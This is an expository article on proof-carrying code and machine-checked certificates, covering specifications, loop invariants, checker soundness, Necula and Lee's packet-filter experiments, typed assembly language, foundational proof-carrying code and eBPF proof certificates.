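# Proof-carrying code and checked certificates: what a passed check establishes and what it leaves open

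## Programs, specifications, proofs and checkers

Proof-carrying code is a technique for running software from an untrusted source. The program comes with a formal proof that it obeys certain rules, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. People also attach machine-checkable evidence to the results of algorithms, the output of compilers, mathematical theorems and, more recently, the answers of language models and the actions of AI agents.

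A certificate is data attached to an output so that a machine can check a stated property of that output. The producer supplies the output and its certificate. Before relying on the output, the consumer runs a checker, which is a program that accepts or rejects the certificate. The programming task of returning the largest number in a list of whole numbers is enough to introduce the other ideas.

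### The task and its specification

A predicate is a condition that is either true or false of a given object. "Greater than 5" is a predicate of numbers, true of 8 and false of 3. A predicate can also relate several objects, as in "m is in the list v". A specification uses predicates to state formally what a program or its output must satisfy.

Write v for the list, v[0], v[1], ..., v[n−1] for its n elements, and m for the program's result. The full specification of the task is then:

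- before the program runs, n ≥ 1;
- afterwards, there is some i with 0 ≤ i < n and v[i] = m (the result is in the list);
- afterwards, v[j] ≤ m for every j with 0 ≤ j < n (no element exceeds the result).

The requirement n ≥ 1 is a precondition, needed because an empty list has no largest element. The two requirements on m are postconditions, which the program's result must satisfy. The beginner's guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses these conditions to divide duties between the program's caller and its writer. The caller must make the precondition true and may then rely on the postconditions. The writer may assume the precondition and must establish the postconditions.

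If either postcondition is missing, wrong results can satisfy the specification. Together they allow exactly one answer. Suppose m₁ and m₂ both satisfy them. Then m₁ ≤ m₂, because m₁ is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds m₂. By the same argument, m₂ ≤ m₁, so they are equal. The sample file *maximum.dfy* in Debian's Dafny source package contains the same specification and this uniqueness claim, which Dafny proves without human help.

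### What a proof adds to a test

Here is a program for the task:

```
m := v[0]
k := 1
while k < n:
    if v[k] > m then m := v[k]
    k := k + 1
return m
```

Harrison's *Formal Proof* (2008) treats a program's correctness as a claim about all its inputs. Here the claim is that for every non-empty list, the returned m satisfies both postconditions. A test checks this for one list, and there are more than 10¹⁹² lists of ten 64-bit numbers alone, too many to test.

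If the program instead begins with m := 0 and k := 0, it returns 8 on [3, 8, 5] and 12 on [12], and it passes every other test on positive numbers. But on [−3, −1, −7] it returns 0, which is not in the list, so it does not meet the specification above. An exercise from RISC, an institute for symbolic computation in Austria, uses the same program, which is correct there because the precondition limits the list to non-negative numbers.

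A proof for all lists must cover a loop that may run any number of times. Such proofs usually use a loop invariant, a predicate that is true each time the program reaches the top of the loop. For the original program, the invariant is that m is in the list, that 1 ≤ k ≤ n, and that v[j] ≤ m for every j below k.

At the start, m is v[0] and k is 1, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds at the top of some pass, with k < n. If v[k] is greater than m, the program sets m to v[k]. The new m is in the list, and no earlier element exceeds it because none exceeded the old m. If v[k] is not greater than m, m stays the same. In both cases m is now at least as large as v[k] too, so the invariant holds again once k goes up by one. The loop stops only when k reaches n, which must eventually happen. The invariant then covers the whole list, and both postconditions follow.

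The argument does not depend on which numbers the list contains or how long it is. For the altered program, the proof fails at the first step, because 0 need not be in the list. A tester would have had to think of trying a list of negative numbers, but attempting the proof exposes the problem regardless.

### Formal proofs, proof assistants and kernels

The argument just given is in English, so a reader has to judge whether each step is convincing. A formal proof doesn't require that judgement. Harrison defines it as a proof in a precise artificial language that permits only a fixed set of steps. One such step, modus ponens, goes from "p" and "p implies q" to "q". Another might go from a ≤ b and b < c to a ≤ c, which the loop argument needs when m changes. A machine checks a step by comparing its form with the form of the rule, without needing to understand lists or numbers. Hales (2026),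 in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that one could in theory do this by hand, but that the work is generally left to a computer because there are so many steps.

A proof assistant is software for writing formal statements and proofs and checking them by machine. Lean and Rocq are widely used examples. Users generally write a script of instructions, such as to use induction on the length of a list or to try a standard procedure for inequalities, and the software works out the elementary steps.

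The kernel is the small program inside a proof assistant that checks each of those detailed steps. The software around it can be large, complicated and full of mistakes. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* that users need not trust that software, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof it builds. Dafny instead relies on an automatic prover called Z3, so its users trust a much bigger program than a kernel.

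### Why the consumer need not trust the producer

Checking a proof is very different from finding one. Harrison writes Proves(m, n) for the relation "m is a valid proof of the statement n". A program can always decide whether this relation holds, because it only has to compare a finite object with a fixed set of rules. To find a proof, a program has to search for a suitable m. Church and Turing showed that no program can decide, for every statement, whether such an m exists, even in first-order logic, the standard formal language for "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". A program can try every candidate proof in turn, which will succeed if there is a proof but may never end if there is none.

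Answers to single problems are also often easier to check than to find. Lecture slides from Boston University (2026) give the example of a path through a network that visits every point exactly once. Such a path may be very hard to find, but to check a candidate, a machine only has to confirm that each point appears once and that each step follows an actual link.

Checking a certificate does not always take less work than computing the answer. In the largest-number task, if a producer sends m together with the position i where it occurs, the consumer has to look up v[i] and compare every element with m. This is about as much work as finding the largest number from scratch. A proof about the program saves more work, because the consumer checks it once and can then run the program on as many lists as it likes.

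In either case the checker examines only the statement and the certificate. The producer may have found the proof by insight, by months of blind search or with a language model, but the method does not affect whether the steps obey the rules, so nobody has to rely on the producer's honesty. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, writes that stored low-level proofs are attractive because somebody who absolutely distrusts the supplied proof can write their own checker, and then has to trust only that checker and the logic. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, adds that such a checker can be far smaller and easier to understand than almost any serious formal proof, so a sceptic can read the checker instead of the proof.

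The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain accidental mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or be written to mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group and recommends stricter checks for them.

### Soundness and completeness

A checker is sound if every output it accepts satisfies the formal statement. It is complete if every output that satisfies the formal statement has a certificate that the checker accepts.

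The checker receives v, m and a position i, and accepts when v[i] = m and no element exceeds m. It is sound because acceptance requires both postconditions to hold. It is also complete because a true largest number occurs at some position, and the producer can send that position. If a bug makes the checker skip the last element, it will accept 5 as the largest number in [5, 2, 9], so it is no longer sound, though it is still complete. If the checker instead does all the right comparisons but also rejects every negative m, it is still sound because it never accepts a wrong answer, but it is incomplete because it rejects the correct answer, −1, for [−3, −1, −7].

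Soundness matters most to a consumer worried about bad outputs. But a checker that rejects everything is sound and useless, so some completeness matters too. Full completeness is often unattainable. Harrison points out that any sound formal proof system leaves some true statements about the natural numbers without a proof. Practical tools also fail to prove some provable claims. According to its guide, Dafny may report an error because the code conflicts with the specification or because Dafny failed to find the proof. A rejection therefore does not show that the claim is false.

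### From "the check passed" to "the claim is true"

Soundness connects the checker's acceptance to a formal statement, but people usually care about a fact about the world, such as how high a river rose. Suppose v holds a year of daily water levels from one gauge, in centimetres. A contractor reports that the highest level of the year was 412 and sends the position of that reading as a certificate. The checker accepts it. This supports the claim about the river only if five things hold.

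1. The checker works. The code must carry out the test its designers intended, on a computer that runs it properly. If the loop stops one element early, it will miss a reading of 431 on 31 December.

2. The formal statement follows from acceptance. A checker can do exactly what its designers intended and still test too little. One designed to compare 412 with twenty readings picked at random may contain no bug at all, yet its acceptance does not imply that no reading exceeds 412. A checker that meets this condition and also works as designed is sound in actual use.

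3. The model of the machine or world fits. The proof about the program takes for granted that the list stays the same while the loop runs. On a real computer, other software may overwrite a reading that the loop has already passed. The list is itself a model of the river, with one number standing for a whole day, and the water may have peaked at night between two readings. Pollack's view is that some uncertainty of this sort always remains, because nobody can model the physical world completely.

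4. The formal statement matches the request. Perhaps the person who asked wanted the largest departure from the normal level, in which case a drought could matter more than a flood. The definitions inside the statement count too. Avigad and colleagues give the example of a proof that "mul x y" equals "mul y x", which establishes nothing about multiplication if "mul" does not actually define multiplication. Pollack argues that no machine can settle this question, since one side of the comparison is informal. A person has to read the formal statement, the definitions it depends on and any outstanding assumptions, though not the proof itself.

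5. The facts fed in are true. If the gauge slipped on its post in March, every later step can be flawless and the answer still wrong. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) describes what a kernel certifies as a conditional: the conclusion follows from the stated hypotheses. Whether the hypotheses are true is a separate matter. The precondition n ≥ 1 is a hypothesis of this kind, and so, for the claim about the river, is the accuracy of each reading.

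The boundaries are somewhat blurred. One could blame the missed night-time peak on a poor model of the river, or on a formal statement that should have been about something other than daily readings. The label matters little as long as somebody looks for the problem.

When one of these conditions fails, the claim may still be true, but acceptance no longer gives the consumer a reason to believe it. For example, the level may have peaked at 412 even though the checker skipped the last reading. The trusted base is everything that must be right for acceptance to mean what people take it to mean. Harrison observes that testing is open to similar doubts, since the expected results may be wrong and the test environment may differ from the one where the system will run.

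Proofs in pure mathematics rely on fewer outside assumptions, because they involve no measurements or models of a physical system, and a theorem's hypotheses are part of the theorem. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller 2026), a study of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, separates three questions: whether the statement is derivable in the formal theory, whether the checking process is sound as implemented, and whether the formal statement is faithful to the intended claim. Pollack points out that belief in a machine-checked proof still depends partly on knowledge of the physical world, because a physical computer did the checking.

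## Proof-carrying code as Necula and Lee designed it

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, introduced proof-carrying code as a way for an operating system to run machine code from untrusted sources. They applied it to code that runs in the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls memory and devices. Code runs fastest inside the kernel's own memory, but there it can also overwrite data the whole machine depends on.

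The main practical case was the packet filter. Data crosses a network in small units called packets, and a filter selects the few that a monitoring program usually needs, such as those addressed to one port. Necula (1997) explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* that if the kernel runs the program's own filter, it can discard the other packets at once and avoid switching to the program for each one. The filter runs on every incoming packet, so even small delays add up.

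System designers already had several ways to make such code safe. Under the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), the kernel interprets filters written in a small restricted language and checks their memory accesses at run time, which is slow. Software fault isolation inserts checks into the machine code before risky memory operations. SPIN, an experimental operating system, accepts extensions only in the safe part of the language Modula-3 and relies on a trusted compiler. A digital signature adds no run-time overhead, but it only establishes where the code came from, not that it is safe.

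### The protocol

Necula and Lee moved the work of checking to a single step before the code first runs. The protocol goes as follows.

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. This contains a precondition, which states what the consumer guarantees whenever it calls the code, a procedure for computing a verification condition from machine code, and the rules that a proof may use. It can also contain a postcondition.
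2. The producer writes the machine code, by hand or with a compiler, and attaches an invariant to each loop.
3. The producer runs the published procedure on the code, proves the resulting verification condition, and sends the code, the invariants and the proof together.
4. The consumer runs the same procedure on the code that arrived, so it never relies on the producer's copy of the formula.
5. The consumer checks that the proof follows the rules and proves this formula and not some other one.
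6. If the check succeeds, the consumer can run the code any number of times without adding run-time checks.

Necula and Lee define safety using an abstract version of the DEC Alpha, the processor they used. This abstract machine checks whether the policy allows each memory access before performing it, and gets stuck if it doesn't. A program is safe if it never gets stuck. Their safety theorem covers any program that has a proof of its verification condition and starts in a state that satisfies the precondition. At every point, such a program either has returned with the postcondition true or can take another step.

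The real Alpha performs no such tests. A program that would pass all of them behaves the same without them, so the consumer can run it at full speed.

The loop invariants come from the same untrusted producer as the code, but they can do no harm. The verification condition requires each invariant to hold when the loop begins and after every pass, as in the proof about the largest-number program. If an invariant is false on entry or after some pass, the producer cannot prove the condition, provided the proof rules are sound. If it is true but too weak, the producer cannot prove that the later memory accesses are safe.

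### A table entry that is only sometimes writable

Necula and Lee illustrate the method with a kernel that keeps a table of information about users' processes. Each entry has two consecutive 8-byte words, a tag followed by a data word. A process may install code that reads its own entry. The code may change the data word only if the tag is nonzero, and it must not access other entries.

The kernel calls the code with the address of the tag in register r0. Write rd(a) for "the program may read the word at address a", wr(a) for "the program may write there", and mem[a] for the word stored at a. The signs ⊕ and ⊖ stand for addition and subtraction on 64-bit numbers, which wrap around at 2⁶⁴. The precondition then has four parts:

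- r0 mod 2⁶⁴ = r0 (the register holds a proper 64-bit value);
- rd(r0) (the tag is readable);
- rd(r0 ⊕ 8) (the data word is readable);
- if mem[r0] ≠ 0, then wr(r0 ⊕ 8) (a nonzero tag makes the data word writable).

The precondition does not mention other entries, which is enough to protect them. The producer must prove that every access is allowed, and the precondition provides no facts that could prove this for any other address. The postcondition is "true", so the policy places no requirement on the final state.

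This program adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it:

```
1     ADDQ r0, 8, r1     address of the data word into r1
2     LDQ  r0, 8(r0)     data word into r0
3     LDQ  r2, -8(r1)    tag into r2
4     ADDQ r0, 1, r0     add 1 to the data
5     BEQ  r2, L1        if the tag is 0, skip to L1
6     STQ  r0, 0(r1)     write the data back
7 L1: RET                return
```

Necula and Lee deliberately made the code slightly awkward. It loads the data and adds 1 before testing the tag, and it reuses r0, which first holds an address and then the data. Programmers and compilers do such things for speed, and Necula and Lee meant the example to show that they need not hinder a proof.

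The consumer computes the verification condition from the last instruction back to the first. At each instruction, it works out what must be true beforehand for the rest of the program to run safely. A load adds the requirement that its address be readable, and a store that its address be writable. A branch requires each path to be safe under the condition that leads to it. When an instruction puts a new value in a register, the consumer replaces that register's name in the requirements from later instructions with an expression for the new value.

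| Before instruction | What must hold, after trivial simplifications |
|---|---|
| 7 (return) | true |
| 6 (store) | wr(r1) |
| 5 (branch) | if r2 ≠ 0, then wr(r1) |
| 4 (add 1) | if r2 ≠ 0, then wr(r1) |
| 3 (load tag) | rd(r1 ⊖ 8); and if mem[r1 ⊖ 8] ≠ 0, then wr(r1) |
| 2 (load data) | rd(r0 ⊕ 8); rd(r1 ⊖ 8); and if mem[r1 ⊖ 8] ≠ 0, then wr(r1) |
| 1 (compute address) | rd(r0 ⊕ 8); rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8); and if mem[r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8] ≠ 0, then wr(r0 ⊕ 8) |

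The full verification condition, which Necula and Lee call the safety predicate, is that the precondition implies the last row for every value of r0 and every state of memory. It contains no instructions, so proving it takes only ordinary logic.

The proof must meet three requirements. The first, rd(r0 ⊕ 8), is already in the precondition. The second, rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8), follows from rd(r0), which is also in the precondition, because an arithmetic rule gives r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 = r0. For the third, suppose that mem[r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8] ≠ 0. Then mem[r0] ≠ 0 by the same equation, and modus ponens with the last part of the precondition gives wr(r0 ⊕ 8).

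The arithmetic rule says that adding 8 to a number and then subtracting 8 returns the original number. On a 64-bit machine, this holds only if the original number is below 2⁶⁴, because the result always is. The first part of the precondition provides the fact that the original number is below 2⁶⁴.

The abstract machine also leaves out interrupts, caches and timing. The proof therefore assumes that nothing else sets the tag to zero after instruction 3 reads it and before instruction 6 writes the data.

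### Checking a proof by checking types

The consumer needs a quick and reliable way to check the proof. Necula and Lee encode it in the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a formal language for describing logics. LF uses types to catch mistakes in proofs, much as programming languages use them to catch mistakes such as passing text to a function that takes a number.

Each formula F has a type, "proofs of F", and each proof rule is a function. Modus ponens, for example, is a function that takes a proof of "p implies q" and a proof of p, and returns a proof of q. If a producer applies it to a proof of "p implies q" and a proof of something other than p, the types do not match. A complete proof is an expression built from such functions. The consumer works out the expression's type and compares it with "proofs of V", where V is the verification condition the consumer has computed.

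Necula and Lee's type checker was about five pages of C, which they considered short enough for a sceptic to rewrite. It checked the table-entry proof in 1.4 milliseconds. The checker does not depend on a particular safety policy. In his 1997 paper, Necula changed only the list of symbols and rules to apply the same implementation to a different problem, machine code that extends the supporting software of the language Standard ML.

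LF proofs repeat formulas because every use of a rule names the formulas involved. Necula's later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, gives the example of a proof that F implies "F and F". The formula contains F three times, but its LF proof contains six copies. In larger proofs this repetition wastes both space and checking time. Necula's remedy leaves out the copies that the checker can recover from the verification condition during checking.

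### Why tampering is harmless

Suppose somebody intercepts the table-entry program and deletes instruction 5, so that it writes the data word whatever the tag is. The consumer computes a new verification condition from the altered code, and this condition requires wr(r0 ⊕ 8) unconditionally. The enclosed proof does not prove that, so the consumer rejects the program. No other proof could work either, because the precondition allows writing only when the tag is nonzero.

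If the attacker changes instruction 4 to add 1,000 instead of 1, the verification condition stays the same, since it contains nothing about the value the program writes, and the old proof still passes. The program now does something its author never intended, but it still reads and writes only where the policy allows.

An attacker can alter the proof instead. The altered proof will usually contain an invalid step or prove the wrong formula, and the consumer will reject it. If it is still a valid proof of the right formula, the code is as safe as before. An attacker who replaces both the code and the proof with a new matching pair is in the same position as the original producer, whom the consumer did not need to trust.

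Necula's 1997 paper describes any such change as either detected or "harmless with respect to the safety policy". A change that is harmless in this sense can still make the result wrong. Adding 1,000 does no damage to the rest of the kernel, but the user who wanted to add 1 gets a wrong number. A signature from the original author would have exposed the change, so a user who cares about both safety and the author's intentions could reasonably ask for a proof and a signature.

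### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, which they wrote by hand in Alpha assembly language. The policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. All branches had to go forward, so every filter was certain to finish. The precondition was that the packet was at least 64 bytes long, the minimum on an Ethernet network, and did not overlap the scratch area.

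| Filter | Packets it should accept | Instructions | Code, proof and symbol table (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Finding one took 5 to 10 seconds when the theorem prover needed no help, which was thousands of times longer than checking it. Necula and Lee call their prover "admittedly a toy". It sometimes couldn't finish a proof until a programmer supplied another fact about arithmetic, but it stored these facts, and in time it could handle most practical packet filters without help.

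Necula and Lee timed the filters on a 175 MHz workstation, using 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The proof-carrying filters were about ten times as fast as the BPF versions and about 25% faster than those with software fault isolation. Necula's 1997 paper reports that they were twice as fast as the Modula-3 versions.

The proof check made the proof-carrying filters slower to start. Filter 4 made up the time spent on the check after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even the longest of these periods was under half a minute.

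These comparisons do not all measure the same thing. The BPF figure includes the general overhead of interpretation, and the Modula-3 figure partly reflects the advantage of hand-written assembly over a compiler's output. The Modula-3 compiler also could not determine that every packet has at least 64 bytes, so it kept some checks that the proofs made unnecessary.

The comparison with software fault isolation gives the best estimate of the overhead of run-time checks, because Necula and Lee inserted the checks into the same hand-written filters. The rules still differed slightly, because they let the filters with inserted checks read the whole 2,048-byte block that held the packet, including anything beyond the packet's end, to keep the checks fast.

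Four short programs without loops are also an easy test for a prover. Necula and Lee tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum for IP packets. It ran twice as fast as the standard C version in the workstation's operating system, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But their system could not find loop invariants, so Necula and Lee had to write them by hand. They considered this the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

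A long series of branches can make the proof grow exponentially, because each branch puts the requirements of both its paths into the verification condition. This did not happen in any of Necula and Lee's examples, and extra invariants can limit the growth by dividing a program into smaller pieces.

### Letting the compiler supply the proof

A compiler for a safe language already has much of the information needed for such a proof. It tracks which variables hold numbers and which hold arrays, and before it removes a check on an array access, it must establish that the check is redundant. Ordinary compilers discard this information after producing machine code, but a certifying compiler passes on enough of it for another program to construct a proof about the machine code.

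Necula and Lee (1998), in *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler*, built one called Touchstone for a type-safe subset of C. One of their examples adds up the elements of an array:

```
s = 0
for (i = 0; i < length(a); i++)
    s += a[i]
```

In a safe language, each use of a[i] normally includes a check that i is within the array's bounds. Touchstone removes the check here because i starts at 0, only increases, and is below the length whenever the loop body runs. It then annotates the machine code with the invariant that s is an integer and i ≥ 0.

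The verification condition requires a proof that the memory read is safe. One rule in the policy allows reading element i of an array if 0 ≤ i and i is less than the length. The invariant establishes that 0 ≤ i, and the loop test that i is less than the length. Necula and Lee's prover could do this without human help because it only had to re-derive what the compiler had already established, and provers usually handle arithmetic better than compilers do.

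Necula and Lee tried Touchstone on eight programs, including a sorting routine, image filters and a decompression routine. The proofs averaged 2.5 times the size of the machine code. Compilation took 72% of the total time, proving took 22%, and computing the verification conditions and checking the proofs took about 3% each. On average, the compiled programs ran about 10% faster than those from the GNU C compiler and about 12% slower than those from DEC's C compiler, neither of which added array checks.

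Touchstone removed every array check from six of the eight programs, although for three of them the programmer had to add a one-line precondition. In the other two, the array positions depended on the contents of other data structures, so some checks stayed in the code. When a fact is too hard to prove, any producer can have the program test it as it runs, and the proof can then rely on the test.

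The compiler and the prover are the largest and most complicated parts of Touchstone, but the safety guarantee does not depend on either. If the compiler produces unsafe code, no valid proof will exist, and if a faulty prover produces an invalid proof, the checker will reject it, as in a proof assistant. The consumer must trust only the safety policy and the two much simpler programs that compute the verification condition and check the proof. Foundational proof-carrying code, a later version, reduces this trusted part further by requiring more detailed proofs.

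Typed assembly language reaches a similar result without a separate proof. Perconti's lecture notes, *From System F to Typed Assembly Language*, explain that ordinary assembly language has only one type of value, a pattern of bits, and lets a program add two addresses or jump to a number. Typed assembly language distinguishes integers, pointers to data and the addresses of code, and permits only suitable operations on each. *From system F to Typed Assembly Language*, by Morrisett, Walker and colleagues (1998), describes a translation from a small high-level language to assembly that preserves types, and these types act as the certificate.

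In *TALx86*, Morrisett, Crary and colleagues applied the idea to Intel processors. Each label in the code specifies the types the registers must hold when the program reaches it. A type checker goes through the instructions between labels and confirms that every jump meets its destination's requirements. Ordinary tools can then assemble the program.

The types are easier to produce than a general proof, but less flexible. Necula's chapter notes that typed assembly language treats some instruction groups, such as those for memory allocation and array access, as single units, which limits how a compiler can rearrange them. With verification conditions, the instructions can come in almost any order as long as the final formula has a proof. Both methods have been used beyond small prototypes. Necula's chapter reports that proof-carrying code has scaled to very large programs, and Condit, Chen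 and colleagues built type preservation into a large optimizing compiler (*Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers*, 2008).

### What the proofs leave out

The postcondition for the packet filters was "true", as it was for the table entry, so the proofs don't cover which packets a filter accepts. A filter that rejects every packet would satisfy the policy, and so would one that accepts ARP packets when its user asked for IP.

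Filter 4 shows how easily this kind of mistake could occur. It has to find the port number in a TCP packet, and the port number's position depends on the length of the IP header before it. Necula and Lee reduced the calculation to a formula by hand. The formula takes the 64-bit word that starts at byte 8 of the packet, shifts it right by 46 bits, keeps only the bits that are set in the number 60, and adds 16. For a packet with a standard 20-byte IP header, this correctly gives byte 36.

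If they had typed 45 instead of 46, the formula would have given byte 56, and the filter would have compared the wrong part of the packet with the port number. But masking with 60 keeps the result between 16 and 76 in either case, so a memory-safety argument based on this range holds for both versions. The faulty filter could pass the check and then discard the packets its user needed.

The same gap appears in the other systems. In Necula's 1997 paper, the example function adds up the numbers in a list, but its postcondition only requires the result to be an integer. Morrisett, Crary and colleagues give a similar function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. They point out that the code would still pass the type checker without the instruction that moves the total into the result register, even though it would then return 0 for every n. While developing Touchstone, Necula and Lee found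 one compiler error that produced wrong but type-safe code, which the certifier did not detect. The certifier caught many other errors early, because most compiler bugs led to unsafe code in at least one test program.

The method itself can handle stronger requirements. Necula and Lee suggest a variation on the table entry in which the code must acquire a lock before writing and release it before returning, with the release stated as a postcondition. In his chapter, Necula works out a privacy policy that forbids a program from sending data over the network once it has read a local file. The procedure that computes the verification condition records earlier reads and sends, and each send adds the requirement that no read came before it. This policy is stricter than privacy requires, because it also forbids sending unrelated data after reading a file.

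A postcondition could likewise state exactly which packets a filter must accept. Someone would have to write that condition correctly for each filter, and the producer would have more to prove. The kernel's owner had little reason to require this, because a filter that selects the wrong packets harms only the person who installed it. Memory safety was the property that mattered to everyone else on the machine, and one policy could state it for all filters.

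## What must be trusted when a certificate is accepted

The trusted base of proof-carrying code includes everything that takes part in the check, but not the producer, the compiler or the prover. Appel, Michael and colleagues (*A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, 2003) also count specifications written in logic, because an error in a definition can do as much harm as an error in a line of C.

### What the original design trusts

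Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, points out that the original design guarantees safety only if there are no bugs in the logical axioms, the typing rules, the proof checker or the program that computes the verification condition. The design also needs a formal account of the machine, and Necula and Lee built theirs into that program. Their table-entry example, in which code may write a data word only if its tag is nonzero, can illustrate how each part could fail.

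- **The generator of verification conditions.** Suppose a bug makes it ignore store instructions. The condition then no longer requires the data word to be writable, and a program that writes without testing the tag will pass. Producer and consumer run the same generator, so computing the formula twice does not expose the mistake.
- **The logical and typing rules.** A rule that a ≤ a ⊕ 8 looks harmless, but 64-bit addition wraps around. If a is 2⁶⁴ − 4, then a ⊕ 8 is 4, and the rule gives 2⁶⁴ − 4 ≤ 4. Ordinary logic can derive anything from a false statement, including the verification condition of any program.
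- **The checker's own code.** If it forgets to compare the formula that the proof establishes with the one the consumer computed, a correct proof of something trivial will do.
- **The account of the machine.** If it leaves out the offset in a store instruction, a program can prove that it may write at the address in r1 and then write 64 bytes further on, in another process's entry.

The consumer also relies on the processor, the operating system and the compiler that translated the checker.

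Mistakes in the rules have occurred in practice. Wu (2005) reports in *Interfacing Compilers, Proof Checkers, and Proofs for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that League and colleagues found an unsound proof rule in the type system of SpecialJ, an early certifying compiler for Java. The designers of such systems had at best proved their typing rules sound on paper, often for a simplified version. Wu adds that the Princeton group routinely found and fixed such bugs while refining its own typed assembly language.

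### Foundational proof-carrying code

Appel wanted to find the smallest trusted base that proof-carrying code could have. The verification-condition generator was an obvious part to remove, since Cedilla Systems' version had 23,000 lines of C and Appel thought a machine-checked proof of its correctness would be daunting. Foundational proof-carrying code uses no generator and takes no typing rules on trust.

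The consumer instead publishes a definition of the machine in higher-order logic, a language general enough for most of modern mathematics. A machine state consists of registers r and memory m, and the definition states which state can follow which. For example, an instruction that loads the word at address r(j) + c into register i leads from (r, m) to (r′, m′) if:

- r′(i) = m(r(j) + c), so register i receives the word;
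- readable(r(j) + c), so the policy allows the access;
- r′(x) = r(x) for every other register x, and m′ = m, so nothing else changes.

The condition on readable addresses is the safety policy. The machine has no next state when it reaches a forbidden load, so it gets stuck there, as Necula and Lee's abstract machine does. A program is safe if it never gets stuck, wherever in memory it is loaded. The producer has to prove this about the bare list of numbers that encodes the program.

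A producer can still reason with types, but has to define each type and prove each typing rule as a lemma. One such rule is that if x points to a pair of integers, the word at x is an integer. In the older systems, the consumer accepted such rules as axioms. Under this requirement, the producer could not have proved an unsound rule like the one in SpecialJ.

Appel and colleagues built a checker for Sparc machine code with a trusted base of under 2,700 lines. SpecialJ's had 36,000, and those of various Java virtual machines had between 50,000 and 200,000. Most of the 2,700 lines are specification:

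| Part of the specification | Lines |
|---|---|
| Logic | 135 |
| Arithmetic | 160 |
| How numbers encode instructions | 460 |
| What each instruction does | 1,005 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Total | 1,865 |

The C program that checks proofs is the smaller part of what must be trusted, and a sceptic would spend most of their time reading the definitions behind the safety theorem. Describing an instruction wrongly in the specification is harmful, but leaving it out is harmless because the policy then treats it as illegal.

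Appel and colleagues admit that line counts are a crude measure. They mention an investigation that found about one security bug per 3,000 lines in early Java browsers. At that rate, SpecialJ's trusted base would contain 12 bugs and theirs fewer than one, though nobody knows whether the rate applies to definitions in logic.

The smaller trusted base makes proofs much harder to produce and can make them enormous. Wu estimates that a straightforward encoding would take about 420 times as much space as the machine code. The Princeton system avoided this by checking the soundness of its roughly 1,000 typing rules once and then applying them directly to each program. By 2005 it could compile the core of the language ML, without strings or exceptions, and its soundness proof was nearly complete.

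### How a certificate rescues a rejected program

The BPF packet filters that Necula and Lee used for comparison have a successor in Linux called eBPF, which lets users add small programs to the kernel for purposes such as networking and monitoring. The kernel normally checks these programs with its own analyser, the eBPF verifier, rather than requiring a proof. The verifier follows every path through a program and tracks the range of values that each register may hold. It does not track relations between registers, so it rejects some safe programs.

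*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that stores two stack traces, lists of the functions a computer is currently running, in one 800-byte buffer. The first call writes at most 800 bytes and returns usize, the number of bytes it wrote. If usize is negative, the program stops. Otherwise, a second call starts at byte usize and writes at most 800 − usize bytes, so it cannot write past the end of the buffer.

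The verifier computes that usize and 800 − usize each lie between 0 and 800. It then adds the two ranges, which gives byte 1,600 as the latest possible end of the second write. Reaching that byte would require usize to be 800 and 0 at the same time, but the ranges do not record how the two values are related.

The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) lets the user supply the missing argument. Sun (2025) proposed it to the kernel's developers in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. When a safety check fails, the kernel pauses its analysis and constructs the formula P ∧ ¬C, where P describes the path taken and C is the safety condition. If no values satisfy this formula, the program cannot violate the condition on that path.

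The kernel sends the formula to cvc5, a solver that runs outside the kernel as an ordinary program. The solver looks for a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, and the kernel checks the proof before it resumes. In a related system, Proof-Carrying BPF, the compiler prepares the proofs in advance and stores them in the program file, which is closer to Necula and Lee's protocol.

For the buffer, write sym for usize, o for the offset where the second write starts and t for the byte where it ends. Then:

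- P is 0 ≤ sym ≤ 800;
- C is t ≤ 800, where t = o + (800 − sym).

The offset o needs its own name because the kernel computes it by extending sym to 64 bits, adding the buffer's starting offset of 0 and taking the lowest 32 bits. The result always equals sym, but the certificate has to prove this. The whole proof has 33 steps, numbered from 0, and takes up 852 bytes including its terms.

| Steps | What they establish |
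|---|---|
| 1–2 | 800 − sym equals 800 + (−sym), and sym + (800 + (−sym)) equals 800 |
| 3–22 | o = sym |
| 23–24 | t = 800 |
| 0 and 25–29 | t > 800 is false, because 800 < 800 is false |
| 30–31 | if P ∧ ¬C holds, then t > 800 |
| 32 | contradiction |

The proof never uses the bounds on sym. The two occurrences of sym cancel whatever its value, even in 32-bit arithmetic. The verifier lost track of this relation.

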